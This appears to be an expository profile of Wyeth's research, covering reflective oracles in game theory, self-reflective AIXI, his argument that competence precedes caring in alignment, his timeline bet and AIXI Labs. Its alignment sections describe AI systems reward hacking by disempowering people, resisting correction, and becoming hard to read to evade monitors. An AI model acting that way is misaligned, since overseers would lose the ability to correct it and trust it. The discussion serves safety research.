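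This condition is easy to meet for some simple classes of strategies. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, for example, suppose both players are limited to strategies that cooperate until a fixed round or until someone defects, then defect forever. The best response to any mixture of these strategies is also in the class. With richer classes, a player's best response is often missing from the class. Adding it changes what the opponent should expect and therefore the opponent's best response, which may be missing too.

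*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) solves the problem with a reflective oracle, a device that Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano invented in 2015. Given a program, which may itself consult the oracle, and a probability $p$, the oracle answers yes if the program outputs 1 with probability above $p$ and no if the probability is below $p$. If the probability is exactly $p$, the oracle may answer at random.

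That last rule prevents contradictions. Consider a program that queries the oracle about whether it will output 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then does the opposite. If the oracle always returned yes, the program would always output 0, and if it always returned no, the program would always output 1, so the oracle would be wrong either way. But if the oracle returns yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, which is the one case where random answers are allowed. No other probability works. For example, if the oracle returned yes 40% of the time, the program would output 1 with probability 0.6, and the oracle would then have to return yes every time.

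A program can use the oracle to find each of another program's output probabilities by asking whether it is above 1/2, then above 1/4 or 3/4 depending on the answer, and so on. Ten questions narrow the probability to a range about 1/1000 wide. The first program never has to run the other one, which avoids a regress. If a program gets stuck, the oracle divides the missing probability between the possible outputs.

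The strategy class consists of everything that a program with random bits and access to the oracle can do. It includes all computable strategies and a mixture that gives positive weight to every strategy in the class. It also includes the best responses to that mixture, which is harder to arrange because computation may never reveal that two actions have equal value. Wyeth and colleagues get round this with a program that outputs 1 with probability

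$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[1 + V(\alpha) - V(\beta)\right]$$

where $V(\alpha)$ and $V(\beta)$ are the values of the two actions, between 0 and 1. The player asks the oracle whether this probability is above 1/2. If the values are 0.7 and 0.5, the probability is 0.6 and the player takes $\alpha$. If they are equal, it is exactly 1/2, and the oracle may pick either action without harm.

### Known and unknown games

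The first convergence theorem assumes that the players know the game and repeat it forever. Each player sees the others' moves, uses the mixture as its prior about their strategies, and plays a best response. Play eventually comes close to an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain more than a small amount $\varepsilon$ by changing strategy alone. In matching pennies, players who care almost entirely about the next round eventually choose heads about half the time. This is surprising because a player who maximizes expected reward never needs to randomize.

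Foster and Young proved in 2001 that such players would not reach equilibrium if each payoff included a small random amount. A player is willing to randomize only when its options have exactly equal value, and random payoffs almost never produce exact ties. The new theorem excludes these perturbations, and convergence in matching pennies depends heavily on the oracle, which can influence the players' beliefs enough to make two values match exactly.

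The second theorem covers players who don't know the game, or even that other players exist. A player that maximizes expected reward may consider exploration too dangerous, as in the earlier example of the lever, so the players use Thompson sampling instead. Each picks one hypothesis at random, with probabilities equal to the current weights, acts for a while as if that hypothesis were true, and then picks again. In any computable game, the probability that a given player is within $\varepsilon$ of its best response then approaches 1.

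This standard compares a player only with the best it can still do. In the lever example, the hypothesis that favoured pulling had a weight of 0.2, so an agent using Thompson sampling would have about an 89% chance of pulling the lever within ten picks. If the lever ended all reward, no policy could earn anything afterwards, so the agent would count as optimal. The theorem describes where play settles but doesn't guarantee that the players avoid disaster on the way.

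*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016), by Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, had already proved the result for Thompson sampling. It also suggested that reflective oracles could satisfy Kalai and Lehrer's conditions, but did not construct the strategy class or give a proof. The new paper, which Wyeth announced in August 2025, does both. It also extends the oracles to more than two symbols so that players can have different sets of actions.

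The same construction fills a gap in the theory of Self-AIXI, an agent that Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023. Self-AIXI predicts its own future behaviour and picks the action that looks best if that prediction is right, rather than planning far ahead. The 2023 analysis assumed that the agent's real policy was among those it considered possible, but gave no example of a policy class for which this holds. The class built from a reflective oracle is one such example.

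All these agents have unlimited computing power, but programs can approximate them because some reflective oracles are limit-computable. The players must also share one oracle. Wyeth and colleagues call this assumption critical and find it hard to justify for people, but more reasonable for a single agent that uses the oracle to think about itself.

### A predictor that can include itself

In July 2025 Wyeth combined joint prediction with a reflective oracle and called the result self-reflective AIXI. The agent's hypotheses include its own behaviour, so the usual learning guarantees apply to the sequence of actions and percepts. It looks only one step ahead and predicts its own actions after that. This lets it learn that radiation sometimes interferes with its actions, without the special repair that ordinary AIXI needed.

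But an agent that predicts its future actions may not trust itself to follow through on a plan. Wyeth gives the example of an excellent swimmer who wants to reach another island but would much rather stay put than drown. The best plan is to jump in and swim. An agent that isn't sure it would swim after jumping may never jump, and so never find out. Planning the whole route would solve this, but the agent could then no longer allow for interference with its later actions.

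Wyeth tried to prove that the agent is nearly optimal if it is almost certain that it will keep using its own decision rule. He later marked the theorem "currently broken", because the agent can undervalue actions that it doesn't expect to take. He thinks a different kind of oracle might allow a repair, but he doubts that the theorem is true as he stated it.

Work on the predictor itself has gone better. In *Sleeping Experts in the Reflective Solomonoff Prior* (August 2025), Chiang and Wyeth considered experts that make predictions only at some steps. They argued that the ordinary universal distribution makes only weak use of such experts and that a reflective version does better. A February 2026 note adds that MIRI researchers apparently already knew of the connection.

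Kusum (2026) proved a general result of this kind in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, a project that Wyeth and Ebtekar supervised. The reflective predictor learns the copying rule even when an adversary chooses all the other bits. Her proof compares the predictor with a hypothesis that follows the rule where it applies and repeats the predictor's own forecasts everywhere else. Because that hypothesis belongs to the reflective class, the predictor can't do much worse than it. The proof doesn't work for ordinary Solomonoff induction, because its forecasts are harder to compute than its hypotheses.

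The theorem also covers rules that involve chance. If the rule's description and a fixed constant total 100 bits, the forecast is off from the right probability by more than 0.1 at no more than about 3,500 steps on average, however long the sequence. The case with chance is still open for the ordinary normalized predictor.

The largest development of joint prediction came from a Google team that included Hutter. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (November 2025), Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues credited the papers on reflective oracles with solving the grain of truth problem, but only for agents that treat their own policies as separate from the world. The team's agents predict their own actions and percepts together. As an alternative to reflective oracles, the team built a new universal predictor that can reason consistently about worlds containing agents that use it.

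Joint prediction changes what counts as a good choice. If two copies of an AI play the prisoner's dilemma, both should defect under standard game theory. An agent that treats its own choice as evidence about its copy's choice will expect the copy to cooperate if it does, and so will prefer to cooperate. Meulemans and colleagues show that a simplicity prior encourages this reasoning, because a world with two similar agents takes fewer bits to describe than one with two different agents. They prove that their agents approach an equilibrium in which each responds almost optimally to its own beliefs, including beliefs about how much it resembles the others. Those beliefs may be wrong about actions that no agent takes, and the agents approach an equilibrium based on their true similarities only under further conditions.

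## What does he think makes alignment hard, and how soon does it matter?

In *The hard core of alignment (is robustifying RL)* (May 2026), where "RL" means reinforcement learning, Wyeth looks for one technical obstacle that blocks every known approach to alignment, leaving aside politics, competition between companies and incompetence. He thinks the obstacle is the order in which a machine learns things. The machine probably has to become competent before it can learn to care about what a person wants, and by then it is competent enough to interfere with its own training.

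### Uploading with more steps

Wyeth starts from a simple version of the problem, which is to build a given person's preferences into a machine smarter than that person. Taken literally, this problem already has a solution in principle, which is mind uploading. A machine scans the person's brain and simulates it. To make the copy smarter than the original, the designers let it pause the world and think as long as it likes before acting. Wyeth doesn't require the person to be good, and he doesn't mind if the copy's values drift, because people's values drift too, usually in ways they endorse. The copy goes wrong only on preferences that depend on who holds them. For example, if a woman wants to be famous, her copy will want fame for itself.

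He thinks the reverse is also roughly true, that almost any solution to alignment would amount to modelling the person in detail and letting her think for longer. Wyeth had made this case in a September 2025 post, *Alignment as uploading with more steps*.

Brain scanning is decades behind AI, however, so the practical problem is to build a machine that quickly learns to share someone's preferences without damaging them in the process. Uploading avoids this problem because its builders supply much of the knowledge themselves. They identify the person by scanning her brain, and they know enough neuroscience to run the resulting upload. An AI would have to learn nearly all of that.

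### Competence comes first

Designers can't simply write the goal down. Even specifying the person the machine should serve is difficult. "Whoever has access to this terminal" would work until the machine seized the terminal and began serving itself. People also aren't perfectly rational, and no other mathematical description of manageable size fits them. Assistance games seem to work when the person is perfectly rational or when designers can list every way in which she isn't, but Wyeth considers making such a list hopeless.

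Wyeth agrees with most machine learning researchers that a machine can learn a target nobody can write a formula for, as cat detectors do. But a detector trained on indoor phone pictures will probably fail when used on a drone, and he thinks a person's preferences are much harder to learn than the look of a cat. Observing someone at one moment doesn't reveal their preferences, because people want very different things in different circumstances. The machine also has to learn how to act, and there are too many possible situations for it to learn this well by watching. It has to try things and see what happens, which already takes some competence.

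Engineers normally deal with fragile learning by deploying a system, seeing what goes wrong and patching it. This works because people are more capable than the system and can repair the damage. A superintelligence would increasingly decide for itself how to recover from what people regard as failures. Traps make this worse. Pain and disgust keep people away from most traps, such as sharp objects and poison. Developers will likewise select AIs that are good at surviving and being useful, but disabling the people who correct them would not look like a trap to those AIs.

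Wyeth thinks a machine has to become competent before it can understand what people want, so it may be able to resist correction before it has that understanding. This is his answer to the objection that a machine clever enough to resist correction would also be clever enough to know what people want.

The weakest part of Wyeth's argument is his claim that learning must be interactive. Language models learn a great deal about what people want from text alone, before anyone trains them to pursue goals. Wyeth can reply that a model may know what people want without caring about it, but he says only that competence *may* be needed for caring, if the relation between person and machine is complicated enough. So he has described a dangerous order of learning without showing that developers can't achieve a safer one. He concedes that the post isn't as technical as he wanted, and that an ideal version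 would contain an equation for the trade-off between competence and safety.

### Reward hacking, and reading the machine's thoughts

His main example of interference is reward hacking, in which a system gets its reward in a way its trainers didn't intend. In the extreme case, the system disempowers people and takes control of the reward. If people can shape an AI only by rewarding its behaviour, it still has an incentive to do this however long they keep control of the training. Wyeth therefore worries that his argument makes the danger look more temporary than it is.

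Many alignment researchers hope to escape the problem by making AIs whose thoughts people can read, so that people could spot a bad plan or even change the AI's goals directly. Activation steering, for example, adds a chosen pattern to a network's internal activity. Wyeth suspects that such methods may be just a richer kind of reward. He also points out that a competent, misaligned system benefits from being hard to read, and can work this out without any training that encourages it to hide.

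If the developers notice the idea forming while they can still interpret the system's thinking, they can go back to an earlier version and train again, hoping that the next run doesn't develop the same idea. Wyeth calls this a softer version of "the most forbidden technique", which is training a system against the signals used to monitor its thinking.

How bad this is depends on how often training goes wrong. A monitor might catch nine out of ten bad runs and never flag a good one. If half of all runs are bad, only about 9% of those that pass will be bad. If 95% are bad, about 66% of those that pass will be. Starting again is therefore a reasonable safeguard when failures are occasional, but a poor one when they are the default, as Wyeth expects for competent systems.

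He is less dismissive of rewarding the individual steps of a model's reasoning, and thinks that agent foundations researchers, himself included, may have rejected the idea too quickly. A system rewarded for each thought separately has no incentive to plan how to seize reward in the distant future. But he doubts that anyone can train a powerful reasoner this way without also rewarding results, and the combination encourages the model to produce thoughts that look virtuous while it hacks the reward for results.

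Systems that only make predictions are less likely to interfere with their training, but they are much less useful. Cautious agents seem to Wyeth like a real possibility, such as those that hand control to a mentor when things look bad. He still thinks more should be achievable, because people somehow grow up to be kind without deferring to their parents all their lives.

### What he would do instead

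In an undated short post, Wyeth ranked what he would do to help humanity survive the next decade if he had unlimited political capital. He would first solve mind uploading, or at least find a way to raise human intelligence. After that he might try imitation learning, in which an AI learns to act as a person would, though he wants far better theoretical foundations for it. His next choices are oracles, which only answer questions, and corrigible systems, which let people correct them or shut them down. He put autonomous superintelligent agents last and said they should not be built, even by people who intend to align or control them. He thinks the world is following roughly the reverse order, because such agents are profitable in the short term.

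Imitation ranks fairly high because it requires only a detailed representation of a person, while an aligned AI must also reliably care about what she wants. A good enough model of her, when run, already pursues her values as she would.

Commenters doubted the list's top entry, brain uploading. One argued that a partial understanding of how to upload a brain would probably let someone build a powerful AI before anyone achieved an upload. Another noted that uploads can be copied and scaled up, so they could destabilize the world much as AI could. The ranking also assumes that someone can do the hardest part, which is to stop everyone else from building superintelligence until neuroscience is ready. Nobody has the political power to do that.

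### The forecast he withdrew

Wyeth's view of how much time is left has changed more than any of his other views. In February 2025, he argued in *My model of what is going on with LLMs* (Wyeth, 2025) that large language models (LLMs) were probably decades away from human-level intelligence. He believed that intelligence consists of several distinct abilities and that LLMs lacked some of them, probably including continual learning and long-term planning. The history of the field suggested that each missing ability would need new ideas. Frank Rosenblatt invented the perceptron in 1958, but neural networks did not become shockingly good at classifying images until 2012. Progress also seemed to him to be stalling, since no model had yet improved on GPT-4 as much as GPT-4 had on GPT-3.

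Wyeth wrote that a model trained to predict the next word, with a fixed amount of computation for each one, could hardly deliberate across words. In the comments, a reader pointed out that later words can draw on the internal results computed at earlier ones, so training favours working out things that will be useful much later. Wyeth agreed that this removed a fairly important part of his model. A second reader then showed that Wyeth had conceded too much. Information moves up a layer each time it passes to a later word, so in a model with 96 layers, a chain of unwritten thought can be at most 96 layers long, however long the text.

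Models can get round that limit by writing their reasoning down and reading it back. Wyeth knew this but didn't expect it to go far, because he thought rich thoughts were hard to put into words without losing something essential. This was his most serious mistake. Less than a year later he wrote that the post did not "hold up very well" and that he had underestimated how far such reasoning models could scale. He had also doubted that reinforcement learning would start working with the same techniques as text prediction. He suspected that optimism had kept him from seeing the AI companies as competent adversaries who could overcome the obstacles he was hoping for. He also suspected that expertise in AIXI might not help much with such predictions. The post now carries a note that he no longer endorses it.

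### The bet

Most of the later argument was about one measurement, the 50% time horizon. This is how long people typically take to do tasks that an AI completes half the time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) at METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, proposed it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. According to a review of the paper, they timed skilled people on 170 tasks that took between a couple of seconds and eight hours, then gave the same tasks to twelve models.

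The horizon was growing exponentially, and many people took this as evidence that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive before 2030. Wyeth objected in *Reactions to METR task length paper are insane* (2025). If the trend held, the horizon would reach one month between late 2028 and early 2031. He expected AGI to be able to do any intellectual task a person can, including developing important new ideas, which often takes between a month and the length of a PhD. He therefore thought the same graph suggested AGI would arrive between 2030 and 2040, which was about his own estimate. In 2026 he added a note at the top saying that it looked like he had been wrong.

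In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superintelligence arrives within a few years. Wyeth told Kokotajlo that there would be no superhuman AI engineers before 2030, and that he would become very worried if METR's trend continued. By mid-2025, Wyeth put the chance of AGI in the next few years at under 50%, but he thought it was high enough that he should publish safety research quickly and worry less about academic success.

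The two then bet on whether METR would measure a horizon of at least eight hours by 2027. Wyeth expected progress to stall somewhere between 4 and 16 hours, because tasks that long seemed to require a sophisticated understanding of the problem. Another commenter warned that a language model might retrieve a stored solution where a person would have to work one out.

Kokotajlo won with most of a year to spare. Blockchain.News' *Claude Opus 4.6 Sets New Benchmark* reported on 20 February 2026 that METR's estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was 14.5 hours. For a couple of months Wyeth had expected to lose, but the score still surprised him. Kokotajlo asked him to give the money to the charity GiveDirectly.

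The pace also surprised a researcher at METR, who wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that forecasts made only a month earlier were already much too conservative. When those forecasts were made, the best model had a time horizon of about five hours, and the long-term trend implied a little under 20 hours by the end of 2026, or almost two doublings. By February, Opus 4.6 had completed about one and a half of those doublings.

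The exact figure is less reliable than the outcome of the bet. The original timings stopped at eight hours, and by February METR considered its tasks nearly too easy to measure the best models. In a January note for METR (2026), one of the paper's main authors had also warned that many people overstate the precision of these estimates, and that a time horizon isn't how long an AI can work independently.

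Wyeth said his change of mind didn't rest mainly on this number. He now considered very short timelines more likely than not, but still saw a substantial chance that AGI would take much longer. He thought some implications of his old model still held, such as the difficulty of getting AI models to reason in "neuralese", their own internal code, rather than in words.

### Original insight

The key claim in Wyeth's February 2025 post was that language models had "never done anything important". He said they had proved no theorem anyone cared about and made no new connection in any science. When a reader asked what he would think if an AI was the main contributor to a paper in pure mathematics or theoretical physics, Wyeth replied that it would completely change his mind if the result was true and reasonably interesting.

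Reports of AI proofs were common by that autumn, and Wyeth explained why he had so far discounted them. Sometimes the model had only written code to check cases or improve a bound, or an expert had worked with it for so long that it was unclear who was directing the proof. Other times the result wasn't new, people improved on it at once, or nobody cared about it. When OpenAI announced that GPT-5.2 had solved an open problem in learning theory without help, he wondered whether this was the first result to meet his standard.

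By November 2026, AI had passed the test Wyeth set in February 2025. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He had found the proof with the company's model Claude, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the computer-checked version in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Alpöge had guided the approach, but Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) on a case where the AI contributed more. Khanna, Putterman and Song wrote that same month that an AI had generated the main ideas of their new algorithm for finding minimum spanning trees, the sets of links that connect a network with the lowest total weight.

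### AIXI Labs

Short timelines also changed what Wyeth works on. When he and his colleagues, including Aram Ebtekar, announced AIXI Labs in July 2026, they said he was moving from curiosity-driven agent foundations to direct work on safety, partly because his model of LLMs had led him to such poor predictions. The Alignment Project of the UK's AI Security Institute and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund are funding the lab, and Wyeth also has a grant from Coefficient Giving.

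The lab's first aim is to strengthen the scientific case that superintelligence could be catastrophic. It plans to develop a theory of learning that accounts for both modern AI and the loss of human control, and to support it with surprising experimental results. This would help most if alignment is very hard and scientists can show that it is, because the evidence would eventually justify a pause. The founders expect their work to make the danger easier to demonstrate, but they promise to publish contrary findings too.

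The second aim is to build prototypes of safer agents and persuade the leading companies to use them. The designs draw on Michael Cohen's work on cautious variants of AIXI. The founders think the plan is likely to succeed only if alignment is fairly easy and there is slightly more time than they fear. They planned to run more experiments starting with the next round of fellowships. Wyeth's first technical post after the launch, *An anytime algorithm for mixing the computable measures* (August 2026), was still theoretical.

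One commenter asked what would happen if the lab found a way to build a working version of AIXI, since such an agent would by design care only about its goal. A member of the lab replied that the agenda didn't include building approximations to AIXI, and that the lab would if anything argue against training language models to be more like it. Another reply conceded that language models are the best approximations of AIXI so far, and that some people who had thought hard about AIXI may have played key roles at the companies building them. It defended the work by arguing that only useless research is completely safe, and that engineers usually achieve a capability before anyone can explain it. The second point is a fair account of how deep learning has developed, but the defense doesn't include a rule for deciding which results to withhold.

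A longer objection concerned the lab's founding belief that agents trained by reinforcement over long periods become more like AIXI as they grow more powerful. The commenter argued that AIXI solves the wrong problem, because in practice people use reward to signal what they want, while AIXI treats reward as the thing to maximize. It is therefore no surprise that AIXI pursues reward without regard for what people meant by it. Companies have settled on training models first on human text and then on short tasks with a fairly secure reward. The commenter thought they chose this method because it conveys their wishes reasonably well, and that they would move to longer tasks only if training still did so. The commenter wanted to see a series of agents that get steadily better at understanding people until one suddenly disregards what people want.

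Wyeth had made part of this criticism himself in May, when he wrote that reinforcement learning may fail to engage with alignment because it assumes an agent perfectly aligned to the wrong thing. But he disagrees about what companies will do next, and expects training on longer and more varied tasks to push systems strongly towards exploring and planning to maximize reward. He knows of no way to build a superintelligence without such training. The founders admit that they still need to make the claim about convergence more rigorous, and they aren't sure how closely real systems will resemble AIXI.
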